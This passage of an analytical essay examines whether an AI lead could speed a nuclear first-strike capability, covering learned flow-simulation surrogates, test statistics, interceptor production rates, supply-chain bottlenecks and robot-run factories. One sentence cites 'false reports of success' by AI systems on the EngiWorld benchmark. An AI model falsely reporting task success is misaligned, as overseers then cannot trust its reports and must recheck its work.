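A score from 2026 is also weak evidence about the mid-2030s, when Pimpale sets his scenario. AI models fail half of these tasks today but could plausibly do nearly all of them by then, so it makes sense to ask what would follow if they did.

### Faster simulations

Flow simulation is an example of how a large speed-up in one task can speed up the whole design by less. To predict the air flow around a wing or missile, a program divides the surrounding space into millions of cells, starts from a guess and corrects it, often thousands of times, until the equations balance. Designers repeat this for many shapes, speeds and angles.

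A model trained on the results of many past simulations can replace the calculation by predicting the flow around a new shape directly. Nerrise, Busch and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics* that such models make predictions in milliseconds to seconds, while a conventional simulation of a car can take hours.

The models in the study also did poorly on unfamiliar shapes. One model's error in predicted pressure was 0.042 on the collection of car designs it had trained on, but 1.02, about 24 times as large, on a second collection from a different simulation set-up. A model of the same kind, trained from scratch on only ten simulations from the second collection, had an error of 0.215. Across the study, adapting an existing model worked better than training a new one in fewer than half of the comparisons. A company that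 wants a learned model for an unusual new missile may therefore have to run many of the slow simulations first.

The alternative is to use the learned model only for the first guess and let the conventional program correct it. *Learned Warm Starts for Steady Transonic RANS Simulations* (Zafar, Abuhanieh and Yiğit, 2026) reports a test of this approach at Turkish Aerospace Industries on wings and whole aircraft. The program needed between a quarter and a half as many steps to reach an answer. The estimated speed-up for a whole series of simulations was 2.1 to 2.3 times, including the time needed to produce the training data and train the model. None of the runs broke down, and fewer than 2 per cent failed to settle on the reference answer.

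Lei, Tang and colleagues (2026) at Tsinghua University report a much larger gain of 15.5 times for each round of an airfoil optimisation in *Reliable and efficient steady CFD from surrogate predictions through Newton–Krylov correction*. An airfoil is a two-dimensional slice of a wing and is much easier to simulate than an aircraft. Zafar and colleagues note that the Tsinghua team extended the work to three dimensions but did not report counts of successes and failures.

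Both groups kept the conventional solver because they did not trust the learned model alone. Zafar and colleagues explain that a model with a small average error can still be badly wrong in a few important places, such as shock waves and the disturbed air behind a wing. Its predictions may be accurate enough for exploring early designs but not for calculating the loads an aircraft must withstand or for certifying it.

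All these models were trained on simulations, which contain approximations, especially of turbulence. A model that reproduces the simulations perfectly will also reproduce their errors, so designers get the same answer sooner but still need measurements to find out whether it is right.

### Amdahl's law

The time saved also depends on how much of the schedule the faster task used to fill. If a share s of the schedule becomes k times faster and the rest stays the same, Amdahl's law gives the speed-up of the whole:

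1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

Suppose that flow simulation takes up a fifth of design time. Making the simulation 2.3 times faster would shorten the design work by 11 per cent, and making it 15.5 times faster would shorten the work by 19 per cent. No speed-up of the simulation could save more than 20 per cent.

The same formula applies to a whole weapons programme. If a ten-year programme is half design and half physical work, and AI makes design ten times faster, design takes six months instead of five years. The physical work still takes five years, so the programme takes 5.5 years, an overall speed-up of only about 1.8 times. The table shows how long a ten-year programme would take with other splits between design and physical work.

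| Share of the schedule that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8.5 years | 7.3 years | 7 years |
| 50% | 7.5 years | 5.5 years | 5 years |
| 70% | 6.5 years | 3.7 years | 3 years |
| 90% | 5.5 years | 1.9 years | 1 year |

Making desk work ten times faster would cut the American average of 12 years to five only if desk work took up about 65 per cent of the schedule, and to two only if it took up 93 per cent. These totals leave out nearly all of the production run.

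These shares of time are open to dispute, and company accounts can't settle them because they show only where the money goes. Design and testing also overlap, and speeding up a task saves no time if nobody is waiting for it. But much of the waiting in a government programme is for reviews and paperwork, which count as desk work even though no engineer is designing anything. A state in a hurry could cut those with or without AI.

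The speed-up k is also easy to overestimate if it leaves out the time people spend checking the AI's work. If an AI finishes a ten-day job in an hour and an engineer then spends two days checking it, the job is only about five times faster. The false reports of success in *EngiWorld* suggest that this checking will matter as long as people cannot rely on the AI to find its own mistakes.

The strongest objection to the calculation is that AI could also shorten the physical work. Suppose the five years of physical work consist of five year-long rounds of building and testing. If better analysis caught enough faults in advance to make two rounds unnecessary, the programme would take 3.5 years instead of 5.5, whereas making design instant would save only six months. GAO's survey suggests that the Pentagon has hardly tried to cut rounds this way, since few programmes reported testing a complete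 digital prototype.

So once design is ten times faster, what matters most is how many rounds of testing a weapon needs.

### What a flight test adds

A simulation can include only the effects its makers knew about and chose to model. In flight, a missile's motor shakes the electronics, the skin heats up, parts with small manufacturing faults carry real loads, and the software has to react to all of it in time. Engineers can test many of these effects separately on the ground, but they can't easily reproduce them all together.

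Realistic testing is even harder in space. GAO accepts a satellite technology as mature at level 6 of the readiness scale, one level lower than for other weapons, because demonstrating a technology in realistic conditions in orbit is so difficult. Much of Pimpale's plan falls in this area, where realistic tests are scarcest, because it relies on large numbers of orbiting interceptors.

An interceptor also has to work against an opponent who is trying to defeat it. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, discussed this problem in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Missiles can release decoys that imitate the heat and radar signals of a warhead. An AI needs good data on the decoys to tell them apart from warheads, and rivals have every reason to hide that data. They could even stage misleading missile tests, so that an AI trained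 on observations of them would learn the wrong thing. Neither better simulations nor test flights against decoys a country has built itself can completely make up for the missing data.

A test record can leave a lot of uncertainty about how well an interceptor works. Pimpale gives a 55 per cent hit rate for the current American interceptor. If that rate came from 11 hits in 20 tests, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 32 to 77 per cent. Three independent shots at a warhead would stop it just under 70 per cent of the time at the bottom of that interval and nearly 99 per cent at the top, and a planner with only those 20 tests could not tell which figure was closer to the truth.

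Convincing evidence takes far more flights. A weapon has to succeed 59 times in a row to show with 95 per cent confidence that it works at least 95 per cent of the time. Showing 99 per cent reliability with the same confidence takes 299 successes in a row. An attacker who could not accept a single warhead getting through might need the defence as a whole to stop 99.65 per cent of them, as in the earlier example of an arsenal of 600. Showing this through tests alone would take about 850 interceptions without a miss.

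### Running more tests at once

Defenders of the faster timetable can reply that a state with cheap hardware would test more. If AI cut the price of an interceptor from $10 million to $1 million, 299 test interceptors would cost about $300 million instead of $3 billion. The state could fly many in the same month, and AI could analyse the results overnight.

Flying many prototypes is especially useful for finding rare faults. Suppose a fault appears in 5 per cent of flights. Three test flights have a 14 per cent chance of revealing it, 20 have a 64 per cent chance, and 60 have a 95 per cent chance. A programme that could afford only a few flights might put the weapon into service and discover the fault years later, while one that flew 60 prototypes in a single season would probably find it before production began.

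Launching many missiles at once helps less when one fault hides another. If the motor fails after ten seconds, the engineers learn nothing about how the seeker behaves in space, even if they launched 60 missiles that day. They have to fix the motor, build new missiles and fly again. Suppose an interceptor has faults in its motor, its stage separation, its seeker and the seeker's handling of decoys, and each fault hides the next. If each round of building, flying and correcting takes six months, testing takes two years, however many interceptors the state launches in each round.

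Two years of physical work would still be a great improvement. In the ten-year example, a programme with six months of design and two years of physical work would take two and a half years, which is within Pimpale's range for the time before mass production. Using cheap hardware and accepting the loss of much of it could therefore save more time than speeding up design any further. A state could also do this in part without an AI lead, if it were willing to pay for the extra missiles.

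Test sites could hold the programme back too. An interceptor test needs a target missile, a safe area for debris, and radars and cameras to record what happens. At one test a week, 299 tests would take nearly six years. To run them in parallel, the state would have to build more ranges, make more targets and train more crews. Hundreds of launches would also be easy for a rival to watch.

AI could reduce the number of test flights by choosing the most informative ones and combining their results with data from ground tests. But the more engineers relied on the combined data, the more their confidence in the weapon would depend on the models that the flights were supposed to check.

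### Why nobody can rehearse the whole strike

More test flights can show that a particular missile or interceptor works, but a disarming strike would require thousands of them to work together, within minutes, against an enemy trying to stop them. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security, argue that no state could test this in advance.

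Winter-Levy's clearest example is a cyber attack on the enemy's nuclear command system. The attacker cannot test its software on the real network, because the enemy might mistake the test for the start of a war. It has to practise on a copy, which can be only as good as the attacker's knowledge of the network, and that network is one of the enemy's best-kept secrets. The attacker also cannot practise destroying every enemy submarine.

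An attacker could rehearse some parts of a first strike against the real target. For example, it could follow the enemy's submarines in peacetime without harming them and record how often it lost them. A long record would be much better evidence than a simulation, but it wouldn't include any evasion tactics that crews were saving for a war. Winter-Levy says that the American navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines for periods between the 1960s and the 1980s, though never good enough for a disarming strike.

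Further trials cannot remove this kind of doubt. Suppose years of tests had convinced a government that its system would succeed 99 per cent of the time against an enemy that behaved as expected, but its leader thought there was a one in ten chance that the enemy would do something unexpected that defeated the system. The strike would then have about an 89 per cent chance of success. If further trials raised the 99 per cent to 100, that chance would rise only to 90 per cent.

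How much this uncertainty would restrain a leader depends on what the leader is willing to lose. Winter-Levy describes a school of thought, long reflected in American policy, that sees losing two cities as very different from losing 20. A leader who took that view and believed that a nuclear war was about to start anyway might accept the odds. The threatened state could not test the attack either, so its leaders could not be sure that their forces would survive. Pimpale suggests that an attacker might reveal its capabilities and hope that the rival gives in. The threat would be weaker without proof that the attack would work, but it might still frighten the rival.

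This doubt matters much more to an attacker considering a surprise attack in peacetime, who could choose to do nothing. Lalwani asks what a president would do if advisers told him that an AI system knew with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. He might not believe them, and even if he did, he might not be sure enough to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons. Lalwani finds it hard to imagine such certainty, because the attacker would also have to be certain that it had seen through every countermeasure. The president could ask for the test results of each missile, sensor and interceptor, but his advisers would have no test of the whole strike to show him.

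## How fast weapons production can grow

A state with a tested interceptor design still needs a production line and a supply chain before it can build any interceptors. The production line is the building, machines, tools and trained workers that turn parts into finished interceptors. The supply chain is the companies that make those parts and the materials for them. AI could finish the design years early, and the state could still have to wait for both.

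A missile supply chain is hard to speed up because each missile needs all of its parts. If S is the yearly supply of a part and a is the number of those parts in each missile, the factory can finish at most S/a missiles a year, and the part with the lowest S/a sets the limit. The PAC-3 MSE, the most advanced interceptor that American Patriot batteries fire, steers with 180 tiny rocket motors, according to *USA mają problem. Rakiety PAC-3 MSE nie mogą powstać bez krytycznych dostaw*, a November 2026 report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. Making 2,000 interceptors a year takes 360,000 of these motors. If suppliers can make only half that number, the factory can finish at most 1,000 interceptors a year, even if it has more of every other part.

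Delays add up in the same way. Suppose a missile depends on 100 suppliers that all have to expand, and each has an independent 97 per cent chance of doing so on time. The chance that all 100 are on time is about 5 per cent. Better planning would help a lot, because a manager who could tell early which suppliers would be late could build up stocks or find a second source.

### How fast output has grown in past emergencies

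The most useful recent study of this question is about robots. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) asked how quickly factories could increase robot production if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They first looked at how fast production of other complicated goods had grown after a sudden jump in demand. Then they estimated how many factories and parts would be needed to make the robots, and how long it would take to supply them.

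They measure growth by the production multiplier, which is one year's output divided by the previous year's. If the multiplier stays at m, output takes ln 10 / ln m years to grow tenfold. The last column of this table shows that time, calculated from their figures.

| Case | Multiplier before the shock | Multiplier after | Years to a tenfold rise at the later rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
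| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.5 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 3.6 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 1.5 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| Small attack drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 8.3 |

Denain and Rivière conclude that a demand shock raises the multiplier by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. That range covers the tanks, fighters and shells, but not synthetic rubber, which started from almost nothing, or drones, for which the factor is only about 1.2.

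Weapons production grew fastest when governments turned their whole economies over to war, as when American car factories switched to military vehicles. Even then, building the synthetic rubber industry took four years. The growth in artillery shell production is a better guide to what a rich country does when it is alarmed but not itself at war, and a shell is far simpler than an interceptor.

A state may also have to build new factories before it can produce more weapons. Denain and Rivière estimate that building one usually takes ten to twelve months in China, or six to nine at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and refitting an existing car plant in the United States can take only six to ten months. Unlike these car factories, a plant that handles rocket propellant needs blast walls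 and wide gaps between its buildings.

If a Western state spent two years building factories and its output then grew as fast as wartime fighter production, a tenfold rise would take a little over four years in total. At the rate for artillery shells, it would take more than six. These totals are probably somewhat too high, since existing plants can raise their output while new ones are being built, and the historical multipliers already include some factory construction time.

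If demand jumped at the end of 2027, the historical multipliers would imply 10 to 30 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030. The study's second method, which counts factories and parts, gives a lower estimate of 5 to 10 million, which Denain and Rivière consider plausible. Most parts are plentiful. The main exception is the precision gearbox between a motor and a joint, since the world makes only enough of them for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière think gearbox production could grow ten to thirty times under strong demand, partly because it needs no clean rooms.

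Denain and Rivière assumed that ordinary human engineers, managers and factory workers would run everything, and they mostly left out the possibility of robots building more robots. Their figures therefore don't include the help that Pimpale expects from AI, and production might grow faster with AI managers. But missile production may be harder to scale up than robot production, because a missile maker cannot easily switch to another supplier's part without testing it again.

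### American interceptors in 2026

The war with Iran has also suddenly increased demand for American missiles. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimates that American forces fired about 1,600 to 1,700 of their 2,330 PAC-3 interceptors, according to Rzeczpospolita. At the 2025 rate of production, replacing them would take more than two and a half years.

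Lockheed Martin could produce about 300 PAC-3 MSEs a year in early 2022, and it delivered 620 in 2025. By the autumn of 2026 it was making about 80 a month, or nearly 1,000 a year, according to *„Lockheed Martin“ ја зголемува годишната прогноза поради силната побарувачка за ракети*, Denar's Macedonian summary of a Bloomberg report. Shephard's *Lockheed’s deal to triple PAC-3 MSE production opens doors to portfolio boost* reports that in November 2025 a Lockheed executive had projected only 750 a year by 2027.

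In July 2026 the Army extended Lockheed's order to seven years and up to $58.62 billion. Lockheed Martin (2026) says that the money will help it triple its capacity by the end of 2030. The Pentagon has made similar deals for other missiles, and Gulf News' *Trump says the US is 'building more weapons than ever'* gives most of the planned rates:

| Missile | Use | Recent yearly rate | Planned yearly rate |
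|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-3 MSE | Stops ballistic and cruise missiles and aircraft near their targets | 620 in 2025, nearly 1,000 by autumn 2026 | 2,000 by the end of 2030 |
| THAAD | Stops ballistic missiles at higher altitude | 96 | 400 |
| SM-6 | Naval interceptor | about 125 | over 500 |
| Tomahawk | Cruise missile for attacking ships and land targets | about 60 | over 1,000 |

RTX, Raytheon's parent company, also has a multiyear contract for the SM-3 IB, a ship-launched interceptor that hits missiles in space. That makes it closer than the others to what an attacker would need after a first strike. Gulf News lists the contract among four RTX contracts worth about $70 billion in total, but gives no production rate for the interceptor.

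Only the PAC-3 MSE has a firm date in this table. In July, Military Times' *US strikes $58.6 billion Patriot missile deal amid rising stockpile concerns* (2026) reported that the Pentagon and its contractors were still negotiating terms and delivery dates for many of these deals. In December, Lockheed's finance chief, Evan Scott, said that PAC-3 and THAAD deliveries had both been ahead of the planned increase during the year, and that he expected to settle final prices and schedules soon (quoted in MarketBeat's *Lockheed Martin Targets $500 Billion Backlog as Missile Production Ramps Up*).

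Going from 620 interceptors in 2025 to 2,000 in 2030 requires an annual multiplier of about 1.26, below the 1.7 for artillery shells and far below the wartime rates. If Lockheed can sustain its autumn pace of 80 a month, it would need to raise output from that level by only about 20 per cent a year to meet the target. The plan shows how many interceptors the government has agreed to buy, which may be well below what industry could make with unlimited funding.

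Many of the interceptors will also go abroad. Foreign buyers financed $4.5 billion of the $4.7 billion first-year PAC-3 award, according to Primary Ignition's *Lockheed Martin Missile Production Gets $300M Texas Plant Expansion* (2026). This may explain why analysts cited by Gulf News expect the Pentagon to receive only about 20 Patriot interceptors a month and no THAAD interceptors in 2026, even though Lockheed reports that its THAAD production is up by half.

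### How long a first-strike arsenal would take

Production of PAC-3 and THAAD interceptors shows how fast a rich state can build a complicated interceptor once the design works. It provides little evidence about whether an attacker could protect a whole country, because these interceptors defend limited areas, mostly against missiles of shorter range than those in the large nuclear arsenals.

Suppose an attacker already makes r interceptors a year, its output grows steadily by a multiplier m, and it wants a stock of K. The time it needs is

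T = ln(1 + (K ln m)/r) / ln m.

If the attacker starts at 1,000 a year, roughly the present rate for the PAC-3 MSE, the formula gives these times for two stocks of the size that Pimpale proposes:

| Production multiplier | Years to 30,000 interceptors | Years to 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.26 (American plan for PAC-3 MSE) | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| 1.7 (artillery shells) | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| 2.8 (wartime fighters) | 3.4 | 4.5 |
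| 4.65 (synthetic rubber) | 2.5 | 3.3 |

An attacker could build 100,000 interceptors within five years, the top of Pimpale's estimate, only with the two multipliers from the Second World War. The table does not include the wait for factories, and it assumes that the attacker already makes 1,000 of the right interceptors a year. Nobody makes the orbiting interceptors that Pimpale has in mind at that rate.

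At a multiplier of 2.8, the attacker would build about 65 per cent of the 100,000 interceptors in the last year, when its output would reach about 100,000 a year. It would need factories a hundred times as productive as today's PAC-3 line, for an arsenal it might have to build only once. The rival would have several years to notice the factories being built.

The multipliers show how fast production has grown in the past, but it could grow faster. A determined state could order fifty factories at once and open them all two years later, each making 2,000 interceptors a year. Output would then jump from almost nothing to 100,000 a year. But fifty factories would need fifty times as many rocket motors, guidance systems and trained workers as one.

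### The parts that limit missile production

Gulf News names solid rocket motors as the biggest constraint on the American build-up. A solid motor is a strong tube filled with rubbery propellant. Workers mix the propellant in batches, pour it into the tube and cure it in an oven for days. They then X-ray it for cracks and bubbles, which can make the motor explode.

L3Harris, the established supplier of motors for the PAC-3 MSE, has a new $4.7 billion deal to help increase production of the Patriot interceptor (Giangreco, 2026, *L3Harris gets $4.7 billion deal to help boost Patriot interceptor production*). Northrop Grumman has become a second supplier, with a $1.6 billion order, and is building a new plant at its site in West Virginia. But the plant will not be fully running until early 2028. It will raise the site's capacity for making propellants and explosives by 30 per cent (Defense Daily,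 *Northrop Grumman Nabs $1.6 Billion Lockheed Martin Order For PAC-3 MSE Propulsion*), and Northrop will share that capacity among several kinds of missile.

Better process control could get more motors out of existing plants. Suppose, as an invented example, that a plant scraps 10 per cent of its motors and its mixers stand idle 30 per cent of the time. If AI removed all the waste and idle time, output would rise by about 59 per cent. That gain could come quickly, but a tenfold rise would still need more mixers, ovens and buildings. AI might also help chemists find a propellant that cures faster, but that propellant would need its own tests.

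**Heat-resistant fabric.** The motors of the PAC-3 MSE missile need a carbon fabric called Raycarb C2B to protect them from their own heat. Rzeczpospolita, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that a Czech factory makes viscose fibre, which ArianeGroup weaves and bakes into the carbon fabric near Bordeaux. Park Aerospace, the only distributor in North America, then soaks the fabric in resin and sends it to L3Harris, which makes the motors and sends them to Lockheed to finish the missiles.

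ArianeGroup cannot yet make enough fabric for 2,000 interceptors a year. Park Aerospace is paying about $5 million in advance towards a new production line, which could start in 2028. Park has also promised $25 million towards an American factory, which it will deduct from its payments for fabric from 2030 onwards. These sums are small compared with a $58.62 billion missile contract, but Park's chief executive says there is little room to go faster because money is not the only limit.

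L3Harris could use a different fabric, but only after a long and expensive certification. AI could help by searching for promising substitutes and planning the fewest tests needed to show whether one works. The Pentagon could also have used AI to find out years ago that the whole programme depended on one plant near Bordeaux, although a careful analyst with a list of suppliers could have found that too. Once the shortage began, someone still had to build a furnace or fire test motors.

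A less specialised part took far less time. GM Defense, part of the carmaker General Motors, delivered its first piece of the missile's casing 22 days after signing a contract in August 2026. Preparations had begun in June, so the work took closer to two or three months, which is still very fast for this industry. An attacker that wanted many interceptors quickly would do well to design them around parts that car companies can make. AI could probably speed up production most here, because redesigning a missile to avoid scarce parts is largely engineering work. The redesigned missile would then need flight tests, which already take a long time.

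**Oxidiser.** Most of a solid propellant's weight is ammonium perchlorate, a salt that supplies the oxygen for burning. The United States has long relied on one large domestic producer, in Utah. In 1988, a fire and explosions destroyed one of the country's two plants, in Nevada, and left the country short of the chemical for its rockets and missiles. Manufacturers have known how to make ammonium perchlorate for many decades, so an AI has little left to discover. Good control software might raise the yield and reduce shutdowns, but doubling the supply would still take another plant, built far enough from other people that an explosion would not kill them.

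The seeker is the radar and electronics in a missile's nose that guide it to its target. It was not the interceptor part in shortest supply in 2026, though it looks like the most difficult to make. Boeing made more than 1,000 PAC-3 seekers in twelve months against a target of 850, according to UNN's *Boeing sharply ramps up production of missile components for Patriot* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report. Boeing now has a contract to triple its output. Much of the work is adjusting and testing electronics, and software already does a good deal of it, so AI could probably ease this limit more than the others.

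Small electric motors move a missile's fins, and the best of them use magnets made with rare-earth metals. China makes about 90% of these magnets and began to restrict some exports in 2025. Each missile needs only a small amount, so a government that planned ahead could store enough for many years of production. If it had no stockpile, AI could help engineers design fin motors that use more common magnets, though the motors would be heavier. AI could not quickly supply the refineries and magnet factories that the United States lacks.

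**Workers and machines.** Lockheed assembles the PAC-3 MSE interceptor in Camden, Arkansas, where it plans to increase its workforce from 1,200 to about 1,850. Output of the missile should more than triple from its 2025 level. If all those jobs were on this one missile, each worker would produce about twice as many as before, mostly because of larger volumes and better machinery. Good instructions and constant supervision by AI might help new workers learn the job sooner.

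Hadrian, a Californian start-up, is installing 24 automated machines for cutting metal parts at another Lockheed plant, in Grand Prairie, Texas, along with robots and software to manage the work. Lockheed employees will operate them. Primary Ignition reports that the two companies signed their agreement in December 2025 and expect the machines to be running by early 2027. Lockheed has also added more than 30 machines of its own and plans to add nearly 100 more by the end of 2026. So a well-funded company can add automated machinery within about a year if machine builders can supply it, though this doesn't show whether robots could do the rest of the factory work.

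Some of the delay comes from funding rather than engineering. Military Times reports that executives were waiting for Congress to provide the money before they invested more heavily in parts and capacity. Better software would not remove this delay, because a company that expects only a single year's order will not build a plant that takes two years to finish. *Lockheed to triple production of interceptor missiles in Pentagon deal* (Fletcher, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is trying to give suppliers more certainty by arranging seven-year subcontracts to match Lockheed's.

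### China's advantage in manufacturing

The United States may lead in AI and still build weapons more slowly than China. *Strategic Edge* (Berger, Bartok Touw and colleagues, 2025), a report commissioned by Michael Bloomberg, argues that American companies moved so much manufacturing abroad that the country now struggles to build important weapons in quantity. It also attributes the problem to the Pentagon's focus after the Vietnam War on small numbers of expensive, secret systems to counter larger Soviet forces, which gave companies little reason to invest in mass production.

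By contrast, Berger and colleagues write that China can quickly mass-produce ships, fighters and missiles, and that it makes 70 to 80 per cent of the world's smartphones. They are arguing for reform, and they give no figures for Chinese missile output, which China does not publish. Outsiders can see new factories and silos in satellite images, but they can't easily tell how many missiles a factory makes or how many of them work.

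Evidence from civilian factories supports the same conclusion. If China can build a plant in nine months and a Western state needs 24, China gains 15 months with each round of new factories. Denain and Rivière also note that Chinese suppliers, assemblers and customers often work in the same industrial districts, so they can correct and improve a part faster than companies spread across several countries. China also has its own supply of the magnets that production requires.

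This is a problem for Pimpale's scenario. If the United States led in AI, it would have to make up for slower construction. Suppose AI saved it two years on design, but its factories took 15 months longer to build than China's. Its lead would be only nine months when production began. If China led in AI, its faster construction would add to its lead, and the threat to American forces would be more serious.

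Berger and colleagues want the United States to replace its custom-built production lines with flexible ones that use AI and can switch from civilian goods to weapons in a war. Such lines would shorten the wait for new factories, because the machines would already be in use. They would be less useful for propellant, which has few large-scale civilian uses.

### Drones

Drone production has grown without most of these delays. The small attack drones common in Ukraine are called FPV ("first-person view") drones because the pilot steers using live video from a camera on the front. Workshops built them from motors, batteries, cameras and circuit boards already sold to hobbyists. Denain and Rivière report that production began in artisan workshops and grew to more than 2 million drones a year.

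This is hard to reconcile with the annual multiplier of 1.32 in their table. At that rate, a group of workshops making 5,000 drones a year would need more than 21 years to reach 2 million. The figure is much closer to the growth in global production of all drones, which doubles about every 33 months, a multiplier of about 1.29. It probably reflects a large industry that was already making millions of camera drones before the war added a smaller, much faster-growing branch. Production in Ukraine itself must have grown many times faster than a multiplier of 1.32.

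Ukraine's drone makers grew so fast because they bought parts from industries with ample spare capacity and skipped the long qualification process that a missile needs. An army that sends ten cheap drones at a vehicle can accept that several will fail, and its pilots report within days on what went wrong. An attacker in a nuclear first strike could not accept failures at that rate or rely on feedback from combat to fix them.

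The United States had less success with military drones. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems in the air and at sea within two years. By the deadline it had delivered hundreds. Some of the chosen systems were reportedly unreliable, or too expensive or slow to build in the planned numbers. The United States had much more money than Ukraine and access to better software, so a shortage of either cannot have been the main obstacle. Ukraine had an urgent need, simple designs and soldiers who would accept rough equipment.

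If an attacker could use drones like these, production would hardly be a problem. Denain and Rivière think the world could make 100 to 200 million drones of all kinds a year by the end of 2030 without hitting hard limits, but they consider a billion a year difficult because of the number of propellers needed. Even this industry would therefore struggle to make Aschenbrenner's billions of tiny drones. The drones would also have to travel thousands of kilometres, and a small quadcopter's battery lasts less than an hour. A drone with the necessary range, sensors and reliability would be similar to a missile and need the same kind of supply chain.

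### Learning by making more

Large production runs usually make each unit cheaper. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, published figures showing that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20 per cent each time the total number built doubled. Engineers have since found similar patterns, called learning curves, in many industries. The cost of unit number n is

C(n) = C(1) × n^(−b),

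where b = −log₂(1 − L) and L is the fraction by which cost falls with each doubling.

With L at 20 per cent, b is about 0.32. If the thousandth interceptor costs $10 million, the two-thousandth would cost $8 million, the four-thousandth $6.4 million, and the hundred-thousandth about $2.3 million. The attacker would get this large saving without any AI. But a tenfold fall in cost would take more than ten doublings, or nearly 1,300 times the original number of interceptors.

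The learning curve depends on the total built, so cost falls faster when that total grows faster. If the total doubles every year, cost falls by 20 per cent a year. If it grows by a factor of 2.8 a year, as American fighter production did, cost falls by about 28 per cent a year. If a factory makes the same number every year, cost falls more and more slowly, because each doubling of the total takes longer than the last.

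Wright's figure of 20 per cent is an empirical average, and the actual rate varies between products. It also doesn't explain why costs fall. Workers get quicker with practice, managers remove wasted steps, and engineers change the design to make it easier to build. Companies with large orders also buy better machines. Economists who re-examined the records of American wartime shipyards found that new equipment accounted for much of the improvement that earlier studies had attributed to experience.

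How much AI could help depends on why costs fall as more missiles are made. If the main reason is that engineers and managers find better methods, AI might find most of those methods in advance by simulating the factory, and the attacker's first missiles could then cost much less. But if people find out what goes wrong only by making thousands of missiles, the attacker will still have to make them, although AI may learn more from each one.

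### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Much of what skilled workers know is tacit, meaning they can do things they can't fully explain. For example, a machinist may hear that a cutting tool is about to break. This kind of knowledge is the obstacle behind Pimpale's doubts about production.

This obstacle may well be temporary. Microphones can record the sound of a cutting tool, and a program trained on recordings of thousands of tools breaking may learn to predict a break better than the machinist does. Machines already log temperatures, pressures and vibrations, and cameras can record people working. A modern factory could collect more of this data in a year than a worker picks up in a career. But the data would come from manufacturing, so the leading state would already need factories to collect it. A country that had moved its manufacturing abroad would have fewer to learn from.

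The history of an American warhead material code-named Fogbank supports both sides. In the 2000s the United States needed to make more of it, but had last produced it in the 1980s. Few of the original workers remained and the records were incomplete. Engineers rebuilt the process as best they could, but the product was not good enough. They eventually found that a modern purification step was removing an impurity from one of the raw materials. That impurity had been essential, though the original workers hadn't known it.

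An AI trained on the old records would have made the same mistake, because the records didn't contain the vital fact. Interviews with every retired worker wouldn't have revealed it either. Careful measurement of good and bad batches revealed it. AI could speed up that kind of investigation considerably, but someone would still have had to make the bad batches first.

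## Factories run by robots

Pimpale's forecast assumes no progress in robotics, so people still build the weapons that AI designs. If robots could do the manual work too, factories could make the machines and robots for more factories, and production could keep growing without any more people. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, estimates how fast this might happen. Its publisher, Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, labels it a rough research note. Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works for the charitable funder Coefficient Giving, made a more detailed calculation in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, he means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost.

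Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to direct human workers first and later to run factories where robots do all the work. Their third stage is nanotechnology, in which microscopic machines might double in number within days or weeks. Davidson and Hadshar think all this will start later than the automation of desk work and go more slowly, because data on physical tasks is expensive to collect and building a complex factory takes longer than training an AI system.

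### AI in charge of human workers

In the first stage, workers wear cameras and microphones, and an AI watches what they do and tells them how to do it better. It also reorganises the factory around them. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the gain in physical output like this:

| Source of the gain | Increase in output |
|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2 times |
| Better-run organisations | about 3 times |
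| More manual workers, as office workers change jobs | about 2 times |

The three factors multiply to 12, which the paper rounds to about 10. The first two come from studies of how much productivity varies among workers and firms, but the third is a guess. Within a firm, the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker, and top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm.

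A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* passed on David Manheim's objection that the best workers may be many times better than average, which would make the estimate too low. The estimate could also be too high, because some firms do well by already employing the best workers, so multiplying the first two factors counts part of the gain twice. Top firms may also have better machines, which advice from an AI does not supply.

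A tenfold gain would raise Lockheed's output of PAC-3 MSE interceptors, even without robots, from nearly 1,000 a year to 10,000, enough to build 30,000 in three years and 100,000 in ten. But having AI direct workers would probably bring much larger gains in assembly and inspection, where people do most of the work, than in making rocket motors, which depends on mixers and ovens.

### How quickly robots could double

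For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar made two estimates of how long the robot population would take to double for the first time. Both assume today's physical technology and plenty of AI to control it.

Davidson and Hadshar first asked how long factories take to produce goods worth as much as the factories themselves. American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022, using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (The note has billions instead of trillions, evidently by mistake.) At that rate, factories that made only more factories would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could make this two to four times faster, reducing the doubling time to a year or less.

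The other estimate starts from the value of a robot's work. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night and was twice as productive per hour would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But a fast-growing robot industry would soon have to build new factories instead of renting existing ones, and building them in weeks would be extremely expensive. That raises the estimate to between one and two years. Replacing the engineers and managers in robot factories with AI lowers it to about a year.

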